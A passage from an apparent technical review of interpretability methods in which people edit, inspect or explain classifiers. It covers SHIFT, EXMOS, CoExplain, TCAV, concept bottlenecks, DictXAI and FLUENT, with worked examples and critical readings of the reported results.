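Their editing method, SHIFT, estimates how much each pattern affects the classifier's predictions. A person then inspects the most influential ones by reading texts that activate them strongly, and sets the irrelevant ones to zero. Retraining the classifier afterwards is optional. The researchers tested SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They found 67 influential patterns in a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language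 model, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two larger models. Their method, CircuitLasso, uses sparse regression to find influential patterns, and a person again picks out those related to gender. The table shows how accurately each classifier identified professions in a test set where half the people in each profession were women.

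| Method | Pythia-70M (%) | Gemma-2-2B (%) | Gemma-2-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 94.2 | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| Sparse probing | 84.0 | 90.5 | 95.0 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.1 | 95.7 |

With retraining, both methods did about as well as training on balanced data, although they used only the biased biographies. On the Gemma models, most of the gain came from retraining. Sparse probing, which limits the classifier to a few dictionary patterns, trailed CircuitLasso with retraining by ten points on the smallest model but only two on the largest. CircuitLasso also runs faster than SHIFT, taking 107 seconds on the largest model compared with 908, but these times exclude the time spent reading the patterns.

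The original result depended on the dictionary. Marks and colleagues tried to edit individual neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. When they instead used balanced data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, switching those off raised accuracy only to 75.5%. The same procedure with dictionary patterns raised it to 88.5%, matching the accuracy the researchers got by choosing patterns themselves.

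SHIFT is meant for faults that nobody knows about in advance, but the researchers had built this fault into the data themselves and knew it was gender. Recognising gender-related patterns also takes no special training. Neither study tested whether, for example, a clinician could find an unknown fault in a medical classifier this way.

Some researchers have since removed the person from the procedure. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes an automated version of SHIFT that serves as a test of the dictionaries themselves. The score is

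S = (A(edited) − A(unedited)) / (A(balanced) − A(unedited))

where A is accuracy on balanced data. On the Pythia figures in the table, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. In the version used in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a second classifier, trained to predict the misleading signal, determines which patterns to remove. That works only if someone has already identified the signal and labelled examples of it, whereas a person who reads the patterns could in principle notice a fault that nobody had thought to label.

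## What involvement does to people's understanding and trust

A person who switches off features in FIND may improve the classifier without learning how it works. The same person may come away trusting it more, or less, for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Studies of human involvement can therefore measure four different outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

- a better model, which makes fewer errors or treats groups more equally
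- a more faithful explanation
- better understanding, which researchers often test by asking people to predict the model's output
- a user who feels better about the system, for instance by trusting it more or finding it easier to use.

Editing a classifier with FIND improved the model, whereas the judges' preferences for LEXplain show only which explanations they liked. Higher trust isn't always desirable. *No Explainability without Accountability* notes that explanations can undermine trust but can also make people rely on a model too much.

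### Choosing a model by timing people

Researchers who want an understandable model usually pick a property that a computer can measure, such as sparsity (using few features), and optimise that. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, measured people instead. They looked for the model M that maximises

p(X | M) · p(M)

where p(X | M) measures how well the model fits the data X, and p(M) is a prior, a preference among models that doesn't depend on the fit. In practice the first factor worked as a pass mark for accuracy. The second was the average, over a sample of cases x, of a human-interpretability score:

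HIS(x, M) = max-RT − mean-RT(x, M)

Here mean-RT is the average time people need to work out what the model will predict for x, and max-RT is the time beyond which the score is zero. If max-RT is 60 seconds and people take 20 seconds on average, the model scores 40.

Timing people is expensive, so the procedure tests only a few models.

1. The researchers train many models and discard those below the pass mark. For census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, they trained 500 decision trees and required 80% accuracy. The best trees reached 83%.
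2. People see one tree and eight cases, and work out the tree's prediction for each.
3. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and an uncertainty, predicts the response time for every untested tree. It assumes that trees that rely on similar features take similar times.
4. The researchers next test the tree with the lowest μ − κσ, where μ is the estimated time, σ is the uncertainty, and κ is 1. A tree estimated at 23 seconds with an uncertainty of 8 comes before one estimated at 20 with an uncertainty of 2, because it might turn out to be much faster.
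5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, for ten trees in all.

Lage and colleagues also examined four simple stand-ins for interpretability: the number of nodes in the tree, the number of features it uses, the average number of questions on the way to a prediction, and the average number of different features in those questions. These measures can conflict. For example, a tree that uses only age and working hours may take six questions to reach a prediction, while a tree that uses eight features may take only three.

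In simulations, the researchers treated one stand-in measure as the truth and found that its best model sometimes ranked very low on another. They also found that the right measure, computed on a small sample of cases, could pick a better model than the wrong measure computed on many. This is their main argument for small user studies, but the simulated measurements did not include how much real people vary in speed.

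The real participants were machine-learning graduate students and postdocs, seven for the census data and nine for a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. They answered over 85% of the questions correctly and responded faster as the search went on. The search selected trees with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for the mushroom data, and trees with the fewest features for the census data. Lage and colleagues suggest that different kinds of simplicity matter for different data.

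That is plausible, but none of the differences in response time was statistically significant. The same people took every quiz, so practice could explain some of the improvement. To check this, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person became only about two seconds faster, but a test of one person is weak evidence. A pilot with crowd workers was too noisy to be useful. Workers averaged 31.6 and 30.9 seconds on two trees with different path lengths, and a full search with that many workers would have cost about $1,000.

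The participants read the decision trees themselves rather than separate explanations of them, so faithfulness was not an issue. The study measured only a narrow form of understanding, because someone can follow a tree's branches quickly without knowing whether they make sense. Experts may want something other than a tree they can follow quickly. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

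### EXMOS: healthcare workers change the training data

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave healthcare workers a more active part by letting them improve a diabetes classifier through changes to its training data. The data consist of eight measurements for each of 768 Pima Indian women. Users can drop a measurement, exclude patients outside a chosen range, or let the system correct problems such as outliers automatically. The data contain a suspicious number of zeros, which the researchers hoped people with clinical experience would notice.

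The researchers compared three dashboards. The data-centric one showed the distribution of each measurement in the training data and a score for data quality. The model-centric one showed SHAP importances and a few decision rules that approximate the classifier. The hybrid one showed all of this. Seventy people completed the study, of whom 25 used the data-centric dashboard, 27 the model-centric one and 18 the hybrid. They included nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees, all recruited through one faculty, and 63 of them were under 30. They had 15 minutes to raise the classifier's accuracy from 80%.

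| Measure | Kind of outcome | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the task | Better model | Hybrid highest (p = 0.004) |
| Quiz about how the system works | Understanding | None found (p = 0.67) |
| Self-rated understanding | Feeling | None found (p = 0.85) |
| Trust | Feeling | None found (p = 0.85) |
| Perceived workload | Feeling | Hybrid highest (p = 0.002) |

The hybrid dashboard helped people produce a more accurate model, but there is no sign that they understood it better. The paper gives no effect sizes, but its test statistics imply that a randomly chosen hybrid user would outperform a model-centric user about 78% of the time and a data-centric user about 68% of the time.

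The advantage over the data-centric dashboard is doubtful. Bhattacharya and colleagues report p = 0.004 for that comparison, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.04, which would miss their corrected threshold of 0.0167. They also report that 88.8% of the hybrid group, 59.25% of the data-centric group and 40% of the model-centric group improved the model at all, but the last two percentages correspond to whole numbers of people only if they are swapped (10 of 25 data-centric users and 16 of 27 model-centric users). Final accuracy did not differ significantly between these two groups, so the claim that data-centric explanations work better than model-centric ones is based mostly on interviews.

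The accuracy gains may be overstated. Participants could retrain the classifier as often as they liked and were told to keep the version with the highest displayed accuracy, which was measured on the test data. Some may have found a setting that happened to suit the patients in that data.

Bhattacharya and colleagues infer from the last rows of the table that the extra workload did not harm understanding or trust. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also had no group without explanations and measured understanding and trust only after the task, so it cannot show whether taking part changed either.

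The researchers interviewed another 30 people from the same faculty, ten for each dashboard. Sixteen considered model-centric explanations insufficient or hard to act on. One had raised the accuracy and seen the explanations change, but said "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". Twelve said that changing the data improved their understanding or trust, but these self-reports don't measure what they had learned.

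Three of the researchers later measured people before and after the task in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025). They assigned 37 healthcare workers to change the data by hand and 37 to choose among automatic corrections. Both groups saw the full dashboard. In the manual group, 84% improved the model, compared with 67% in the automatic group (p < 0.001). The published test statistic implies that a manual user would outperform an automatic one about 77% of the time.

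Trust barely changed in either group, and people who achieved higher accuracy did not trust the system significantly more. Scores on the understanding quiz rose significantly in the manual group (p = 0.019) but not in the automatic group (p = 0.093). The two groups' gains did not differ significantly (p = 0.68), so these results do not show that manual control teaches people more. Some of the rise could also come from answering similar questions a second time.

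### Editable XAI: rewriting the explanation

The users of EXMOS read explanations but changed the data. In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), people rewrite the explanation, and the model changes to match. The system, CoExplain, explains a neural network with a decision tree trained to copy the network's predictions. When a user edits the tree, a program turns it back into a network. Each question in the tree becomes a pair of units, one for "yes" and one for "no". The network combines the answers along a path with

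p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

and combines the paths that lead to the same class with

p OR q = min(1, p + q)

If every answer is exactly 0 or 1, this is ordinary logic. If two answers are 0.9 and 0.8, AND gives 0.7. Answers can take such values because the network replaces each sharp threshold with a smooth curve, which also allows training to adjust the user's rules. CoExplain can then suggest improvements by minimising

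loss = L(data) + λ₁ · L(behaviour) + λ₂ · L(shape)

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises predictions that differ from those of the user's tree, and the third penalises structural changes, counted as the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Users set the two weights with sliders and can accept all or part of a suggestion.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 43 university students. Fifteen could only read the explanation, 14 could edit it without help, and 14 could edit it with CoExplain's suggestions. Each student worked on 20 cases in each of three tasks: predicting income, house prices and heart disease. For each case, students guessed the AI's prediction before and after seeing its rules. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses at each stage.

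| Task | Read only | Editing alone | Editing with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6 → 77.1 | 80.6 → 87.5 | 81.4 → 91.9 |
| House prices | 61.6 → 61.9 | 82.5 → 89.6 | 80.6 → 87.6 |
| Heart disease | 60.5 → 74.4 | 89.2 → 92.8 | 84.4 → 93.9 |

With the rules visible, the editing groups scored 0.87 to 2.01 standard deviations above the read-only group, which are large effects. These scores measure people's understanding, although Chen and colleagues call the measure "user-AI faithfulness". They checked the faithfulness of the explanations separately and found that the trees agreed with the networks on about 97% of predictions. They didn't test whether editing made the explanations more faithful.

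The researchers attribute the better understanding to the generation effect, the psychological finding that people remember material better if they produce it themselves. But the groups were predicting different models. Everyone saw a guideline rule before each task as background knowledge. The read-only group then had to predict a model that differed from this rule by 13.7 edits on average, compared with 3.1 for people who edited alone and 6.6 for those who edited with CoExplain. A model that resembles a familiar rule is easier to predict, whoever wrote it. To isolate the effect of editing, the researchers could have shown some students a tree that another student had edited.

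Assignment to the three groups may not have been fully random, although the paper describes it as random. The 14 people who edited alone seem to be the participants of an earlier design study. They have the same labels, E1 to E14, and the researchers say they analysed the earlier study's prediction results as part of the main evaluation.

Editing had mixed effects on the model. The researchers had split the income and heart disease datasets by sex, and the house price dataset by the age of the house. They trained the original model on one part of each dataset and derived the guideline rule from the other.

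| Average accuracy (%) | Read only | Editing alone | Editing with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data like the original model's | 78.9 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| Data like the guideline's | 49.5 | 71.4 | 75.7 |

Editing made the model worse for the population it was trained on and apparently better for the other, although the overall effect of group in the second row was not significant. CoExplain's suggestions recovered about half the lost accuracy and cut editing time from 7.2 to 3.4 minutes.

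The second row is weak evidence for the value of human knowledge because the guideline came from a neural network trained on the same kind of data, so a student could have raised accuracy there just by copying it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied lay users and that experts might want to edit explanations in other forms.

People felt they understood a model better after editing it. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated their understanding of the AI's decisions at 1.69 after editing alone, 1.36 after editing with CoExplain, and 0.31 after only reading. The questionnaire did not ask about trust, but some students brought it up in interviews. One trusted the AI because its predictions were "in line" with the student's own. In the design study, most participants preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, even when the guideline was more accurate. A model can therefore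 seem reliable because it agrees with people, even as its accuracy falls.

### Correcting a system and losing trust in it

Being asked for corrections can also make people think less of a system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 crowd workers reviewed 90 photographs with boxes around human faces, supposedly drawn by a system. The researchers had drawn the boxes and put errors in 18 of the photographs. Some workers only said whether each result was correct. Others also fixed the boxes and were told the system would learn from their corrections.

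The workers who fixed the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy (p < 0.01, generalised eta squared 0.035) and trusted it less (p < 0.01, generalised eta squared 0.049). Both effects are small, since generalised eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in the answers that a factor accounts for. They occurred whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed constant over the three rounds. The researchers suspect that people remember errors better when they have to spend time fixing them.

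This experiment could not separate the effect of fixing boxes from the effect of believing that the system was learning. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) added the two missing combinations, people who fixed boxes but did not expect the system to learn and people who expected it to learn from yes-or-no answers. The study had 107 participants, and the system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

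The new results for the photographs don't support the abstract's claim that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy when the task had an objectively right answer. Fixing boxes had no significant effect on estimated accuracy (p = 0.050) or on trust, and neither did believing that the system was learning. The only significant effect was that people who fixed boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse (p < 0.05, effect size 0.037). The experiment also isn't an independent replication, because two of its four groups reuse data from the 2020 study.

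Two further experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 computing students, used a text classifier that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer-science textbook and listed the five words that contributed most to each decision. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the classifier's decisions and rated the words, and a third also replaced words in the list with ones they considered more relevant. This feedback is similar to what users of FIND or LIMEADE give when they judge the reasons for a decision.

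| Effect of the kind of feedback on | Crowd workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | p = 0.389 | p = 0.422 |
| Perceived relevance of the words | p = 0.619 | p = 0.430 |
| Trust | p = 0.431 | p = 0.226 |

Giving feedback made no detectable difference to any of these measures. But participants in every group thought the classifier became more accurate from the first round to the last, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. The effect size was 0.166 for the crowd workers and 0.045 for the students. With the photographs, people in all groups had instead thought that a system with constant accuracy was getting worse.

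Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to how subjective the tasks are. A photograph either contains a face in a certain place or it doesn't, so giving feedback means correcting obvious errors. Which five words best identify a history text is partly a matter of opinion, so giving feedback can feel like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. This would fit earlier research in which people liked being able to adjust a system to their preferences. In one such study, users considered the same citation recommendations more relevant when they could adjust the system.

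The explanation is reasonable but untested. The researchers did not vary subjectivity within one task, and they point out that the text classifier's decisions came with reasons, while the boxes around faces did not. Those reasons could have made people more forgiving of errors. The text task was also only partly subjective, because whether the passage came from a history book was an objective question. The new photograph experiment found no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy, so there is less of a contrast to explain than the abstract suggests. The clearest difference was in how people thought the system changed over time. It appeared even among people who gave no feedback on the texts, so giving feedback cannot have caused it.

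None of the systems in these experiments learned from the corrections. This allowed people's impressions to be studied separately from any real improvement, but the experiments don't show how experts would react to a classifier that improves when they correct its reasons. Participants also had to give feedback on every item, whereas users of most real systems can choose when to give it.

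## Explaining a trained model in an expert's vocabulary: DictXAI and FLUENT

Experts can supply the terms that describe a classifier's decisions without changing it. This suits a hospital that has bought a classifier it cannot retrain. But the explanation may miss what drove the decision, as with the full-stop classifier.

Two methods from late 2026, DictXAI and FLUENT, apply this approach to images and measurements. Expert terms matter more for these data than for text, because a single pixel or a single point on a heart recording means nothing by itself. Both follow two earlier methods that explain a network through concepts people choose.

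### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let people define a concept by collecting examples of it. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how an image classifier responds to a concept such as stripes.

1. A person collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. A program runs both sets through the network and records the activity in one layer as a list of numbers for each picture.
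3. A linear classifier learns to separate the striped pictures' lists from the others. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them.
4. For each picture of a zebra, the program computes S = gradient · v, the slope of the zebra score as the layer's activity moves in the direction of *v*.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

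Suppose the layer has only two units, *v* is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one picture is (2, −1). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S for each picture, so an S of 0.4 affects it as much as an S of 40.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures for comparison. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. Few of the dictionary studies described so far had a similar safeguard against meaningless entries.

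To test TCAV, the researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions, some of them wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it had relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. The researchers also showed 50 crowd workers saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a decision. The workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is good evidence against relying on highlighted pixels, but it doesn't show that people would understand TCAV scores any better, because the workers never saw them.

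Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For mild cases, the network responded strongly to a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade, and it often graded these cases as moderate. The one doctor they consulted wanted to make the model give the aneurysms less importance in mild cases. TCAV found a plausible cause of the error but provides no way to correct it.

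A TCAV score can also mislead. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that a concept can have different effects in different layers, that its vector can pick up another concept that often occurs with it, and that the vector can depend on where the concept appears in the picture. The paper's example is a skin-cancer study that used a single layer and included closely related concepts such as regular and irregular streaks.

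### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. In one version, both parts learn together by minimising

loss = L(label) + λ · Σ L(concept *j*)

where λ sets how closely the middle layer has to match the concepts. One model graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, that radiologists had already assessed. Another identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

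For the x-rays, the bottleneck's typical error was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. For the birds, the bottleneck misclassified 19.9% of photographs and the ordinary network 17.5%. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, concludes that bottleneck models generally lose some accuracy but can make up for it when people correct the models' concepts.

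Correction is simple because changing a concept changes the prediction. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted concepts with the radiologists' assessments, the error on x-rays fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, a program looked up those assessments in the dataset without a radiologist taking part, and the researchers acknowledge that showing a real benefit would take careful studies with people.

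The bottleneck also reduced reliance on a spurious correlation. The researchers pasted each species of bird onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test pictures, while the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Several species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one of them. Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to help.

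They trained linear classifiers, much like those in TCAV, to predict the ten clinical concepts from the ordinary x-ray network's internal activations. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' assessments, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models. A network that was not trained on the experts' concepts may therefore represent them only roughly, which matters for any method that explains a classifier without changing it.

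### Concepts that carry hidden information

An explanation built into the model still needs to be checked for faithfulness if its concepts carry other information, although Kumar (2026), in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, writes that building it in removes that need. A concept bottleneck leaks when it passes on information about the label that the concept labels don't contain. For example, a depression classifier's *fatigue* unit could output 0.71 for posts without a final full stop and 0.70 for the rest. A clinician would read both as "fatigue: 0.7", but the final layer could still use the difference.

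*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training examples, so that they no longer match the pictures or classes. A model that still classifies well must be getting its information some other way. Label-free bottlenecks, which get their concept labels from another model instead of from people, leaked strongly in the paper's tests. That model is often CLIP, which matches pictures with text. Sammani (2026), in *CLIP Free Label Free Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, objects that the explanation then depends on CLIP's measure of similarity rather than on what the original classifier learned.

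*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage makes concepts harder to interpret and correct. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) replies that real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept *scales* will do badly unless other information gets through. Both arguments are sound. A model that lacks a concept must either lose accuracy or use unnamed information.

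### DictXAI: describing the input with dictionary entries

*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, October 2026) presents DictXAI, a method that represents that unnamed information separately. DictXAI describes the input as a sum of dictionary entries, called atoms, and measures how much each one contributed to the prediction. Because the atoms are patterns in the data, rather than vectors tied to one layer of one network as in TCAV, researchers can use the same dictionary to compare different classifiers.

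Each atom d(j) has the same form as the input. For a heart recording, an atom might be a single wave of a certain width at a certain time. DictXAI works in three steps.

The first step is sparse coding, which looks for a way to rebuild the input x from few atoms. It chooses the amount α(j) of each atom by minimising

½ · ‖x − Σ α(j) · d(j)‖² + λ · Σ |α(j)|

The first part measures how far the rebuilt input is from the real one. The second adds a penalty in proportion to the total amount of all atoms used, which reduces the amounts of unhelpful atoms to exactly zero.

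The rebuilt input only approximates the original, so the classifier might score it differently. The second step therefore adds a residual, which is the original input minus the rebuilt one. The classifier then receives exactly the original input, so its prediction cannot change.

The third step applies an ordinary attribution method, such as occlusion, integrated gradients or LRP, to the atoms and the residual instead of to pixels. With occlusion, the contribution of atom *j* is f(x) − f(x − α(j) · d(j)).

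In a small example, the input is x = (3, 1), the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the penalty λ is 0.5. We can calculate the two amounts separately. The first minimizes ½(3 − α)² + 0.5α, whose slope, α − 3 + 0.5, is zero at α = 2.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the second. If the classifier's score is f = 2x₁ − x₂, the prediction divides as follows.

| Part of the input | Value | Contribution to f |
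|---|---|---|
| First atom | (2.5, 0) | 5 |
| Second atom | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| Residual | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Whole input | (3, 1) | 5 |

The penalty changes the explanation but not the prediction. With λ = 1.5, the amounts would be 1.5 and 0, and the contributions would be 3 for the first atom, 0 for the second and 2 for the residual. The second atom would disappear from the explanation, although the classifier would still use x₂ exactly as before.

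The dictionary may also contain more atoms than the input has numbers, which allows many ways to rebuild the same input. For example, adding a diagonal atom (0.71, 0.71) to the other two gives two ways to make (1, 1). One uses about 1.41 of the diagonal atom, and the other uses 1 of each original atom, or 2 in total. Sparse coding selects the diagonal atom because it gives the smaller total. The explanation then contains one diagonal pattern instead of two separate ones because of the dictionary, not the classifier.

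Schnake and colleagues point out that with methods such as LRP, the contributions always add up to the prediction. This is useful, but individual contributions can still be wrong when their total is correct. DictXAI inherits the guarantees of the attribution methods as well as the disagreements between them.

### When an entry is missing

If the second atom is missing from the example with x = (3, 1) and λ = 0.5, the first atom still contributes 5. The residual becomes (0.5, 1) and contributes 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, because a leftover piece of the first atom raises the score by 1 and the missing feature lowers it by 1. A residual contribution of zero therefore doesn't show that the dictionary covers everything the classifier used, so the size of the residual is also worth checking.

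A pattern missing from the dictionary can also appear under the wrong name if it resembles a listed one. Suppose the only atom is (0.6, 0.8) and the input is (0, 2). Sparse coding uses 1.1 units of the atom because the atom partly fits the input. The classifier's score is −2, but the explanation assigns +0.44 to the atom and −2.44 to the residual. An expert who looked only at named entries would conclude that this input had evidence in favour of the class.

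Including a residual is still better than using a vocabulary that can't account for what its terms miss. DictXAI currently needs inputs of a fixed size and doesn't handle raw text. If it did, most of the full-stop classifier's score would go to the residual, so a reader would at least learn that the symptom terms didn't explain the decision. Schnake and colleagues don't report how much of the predictions went to the residual in their tests, which would have shown how complete their dictionaries were.

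They suggest adding learned atoms to a curated dictionary to cover what its makers left out. On handwritten digits, a learned dictionary of 800 atoms had a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.017, compared with 0.032 for a curated dictionary of 10,001 Gabor patterns, which are small patches of stripes with a set angle, size and position. The curated dictionary fitted less well despite being twelve times as large, but every pattern in it is easy to describe.

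### Removing a watermark with a learned dictionary

The researchers first tested whether DictXAI could remove a spurious correlation from training data. They added a watermark to every training picture of the digit 6, so that a network could recognise a 6 by its watermark. The watermark was a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature, and they trained five networks for each.

They then learned a dictionary of 400 atoms from the marked pictures. They used a mask that gave the exact location of the watermark in place of a person who would look for suspicious atoms. A program ranked the atoms by how much of their attribution fell inside the mask and removed the highest-ranked ones from the pictures. After training on the cleaned pictures, the networks classified digits of all kinds, some with the watermark.

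| Watermark | Atoms removed with DictXAI (%) | Pixels removed with LRP (%) | DictXAI's gap to training without a watermark (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Dotted line | 5.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Signature | 1.0 | 5.7 | 0.2 |

Removing pixels left grey patches with sharp edges, while removing atoms left pictures that looked almost like ordinary digits. Four other methods, including Shapley values for small squares of the picture, did not improve on the original network for the stripe and the dotted line.

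The gaps are probably a little too small, because they come from the best point on each curve of test accuracy against the number of atoms removed, and a user wouldn't know in advance how many atoms to remove. It is also unclear how the networks were trained after the cleaning. The main text describes training new networks from scratch, but the supplement describes training the original ones further. This matters because Schnake and colleagues argue that cleaning the data prevents future networks from learning the watermark, and further training of old networks would show only that they can unlearn it.

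The test doesn't show the value of an expert's dictionary, because the dictionary was learned and nobody had to name or recognise an atom. The mask also gave the program the exact location of the fault. A person would have to notice that some atoms looked like a stripe rather than part of a 6, which is easy for digits but might not be for x-rays.

### Heart recordings and defined waveforms

The second test used a curated dictionary. The QRS complex is the sharp spike in each heartbeat on an electrocardiogram, and an unusually wide one can be a sign of heart disease. The researchers trained a network to separate narrow complexes (85 milliseconds or less) from wide ones (105 milliseconds or more), leaving out the cases in between. They used 104,212 ten-second recordings, and the network was 95% accurate.

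Their dictionary had 300,000 waveforms defined by formulas. Of these, 250,000 were short oscillations with different positions, widths, shapes and phases, adapted from earlier work on heart signals. The other 50,000 were smooth bumps that represent the slower waves before and after the spike. To describe a recording, a program repeatedly picked the waveform that best matched the part of the recording still unexplained, up to 150 waveforms.

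LRP on the raw signal highlighted the tall parts of each heartbeat, which gave little information about width. DictXAI could arrange the same evidence by waveform width. Its explanations, averaged over 200 recordings of each class, suggested that the network mainly detected wide complexes and classified a recording as "narrow" when it found none.

The researchers then tested this interpretation. If the network defaults to "narrow", noise that hides wide complexes should shift its output towards "narrow". Moderate noise had this effect, but under extreme noise the trend reversed, which a simple default to "narrow" doesn't explain. The moderate-noise result is still stronger evidence than a plausible-looking chart, because the prediction could have failed. The effect also matters clinically, since a noisy recording from a wearable device could make a sick patient look healthy.

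Even a dictionary built for an expert's field may use measurements that the expert has to convert. In the dictionary, a waveform's width is measured at half its height, while clinicians measure a QRS complex from beginning to end. The researchers calculated that a 100-millisecond complex corresponds to a waveform about 50 milliseconds wide. A cardiologist who didn't know this could mistake evidence of a wide complex for evidence of an extremely narrow one.

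The paper reports no ratings by cardiologists and no tests of a learned dictionary or random waveforms on the same network. The comparison with raw LRP shows that arranging the evidence by width helps, but it doesn't show how carefully an expert has to choose the waveforms.

### Microbes and measured spectra

The third test used laboratory measurements as entries. A mass spectrometer turns a sample of microbes into a spectrum, a graph with peaks at different masses. The spectrum of a mixture is roughly the sum of its members' spectra. Schnake and colleagues grew 23 kinds of microbe separately and measured each 48 times, which gave 1,104 entries. Each entry has an unambiguous meaning because it comes from a known microbe.

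They used this dictionary to examine a measure of similarity between two mixtures rather than a classifier. The measure multiplies the two spectra point by point and sums the results, so it splits into contributions from pairs of microbes. In a made-up example, one mixture is 70% microbe A and 30% B, and the other is 60% A and 40% C. A has a similarity of 1 to itself, and different microbes have a similarity of 0.5 because all spectra share some background. The match between A and A contributes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The three mismatched pairs contribute 0.14, 0.09 and 0.06, which is 41% of the total of 0.71. If filtering out the background cuts the similarity between different microbes to 0.05, the mismatched pairs contribute only about 6%.

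The real spectra behaved the same way. Before filtering, much of the similarity came from pairs of microbes that the mixtures did not share. Afterwards, nearly all of it came from microbes present in both, such as *Clostridium tertium*. The researchers knew what the mixtures contained, so they could check whether the explanation named the right microbes, which is rarely possible for concepts such as fatigue. However, they show this result for only one pair of mixtures and give no overall error rate.

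A missing entry would be particularly serious here. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed library cannot represent a contaminant nobody has measured. If the contaminant's spectrum resembled a listed microbe's, the explanation could name the wrong organism.

### FLUENT: scoring experts' rules

Experts often explain a decision with a rule that combines several concepts, including some that must be absent. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) presents FLUENT, which is designed to explain image classifications with such rules. The paper's main example has four concepts and three groups of bees.

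- **Bumble bee:** fuzzy body, and no dense hair on the hind legs.
- **Hairy leg bee:** fuzzy body, and dense hair on the hind legs.
- **Green metallic sweat bee:** green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs, no fuzzy body, and no dense hair on the hind legs.

FLUENT starts from a backbone, a large network pre-trained on general images. One classifier uses the backbone's output to predict the group, and a separate detector for each concept predicts whether it is present. FLUENT measures how often the classifier and each detector make mistakes on labelled pictures, then gives each rule r the score

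w(r) = P(predicted label | class of r) · Σ Π P(detector's answer | true state) · P(true state)

The product runs over the concepts that the rule mentions. The sum runs over every combination of present and absent concepts that satisfies the rule, and each bee rule has only one such combination. A rule that accepts either of two concepts would have three, since the first alone, the second alone or both may be present. A rule's confidence is its score divided by the total of all the rules' scores.

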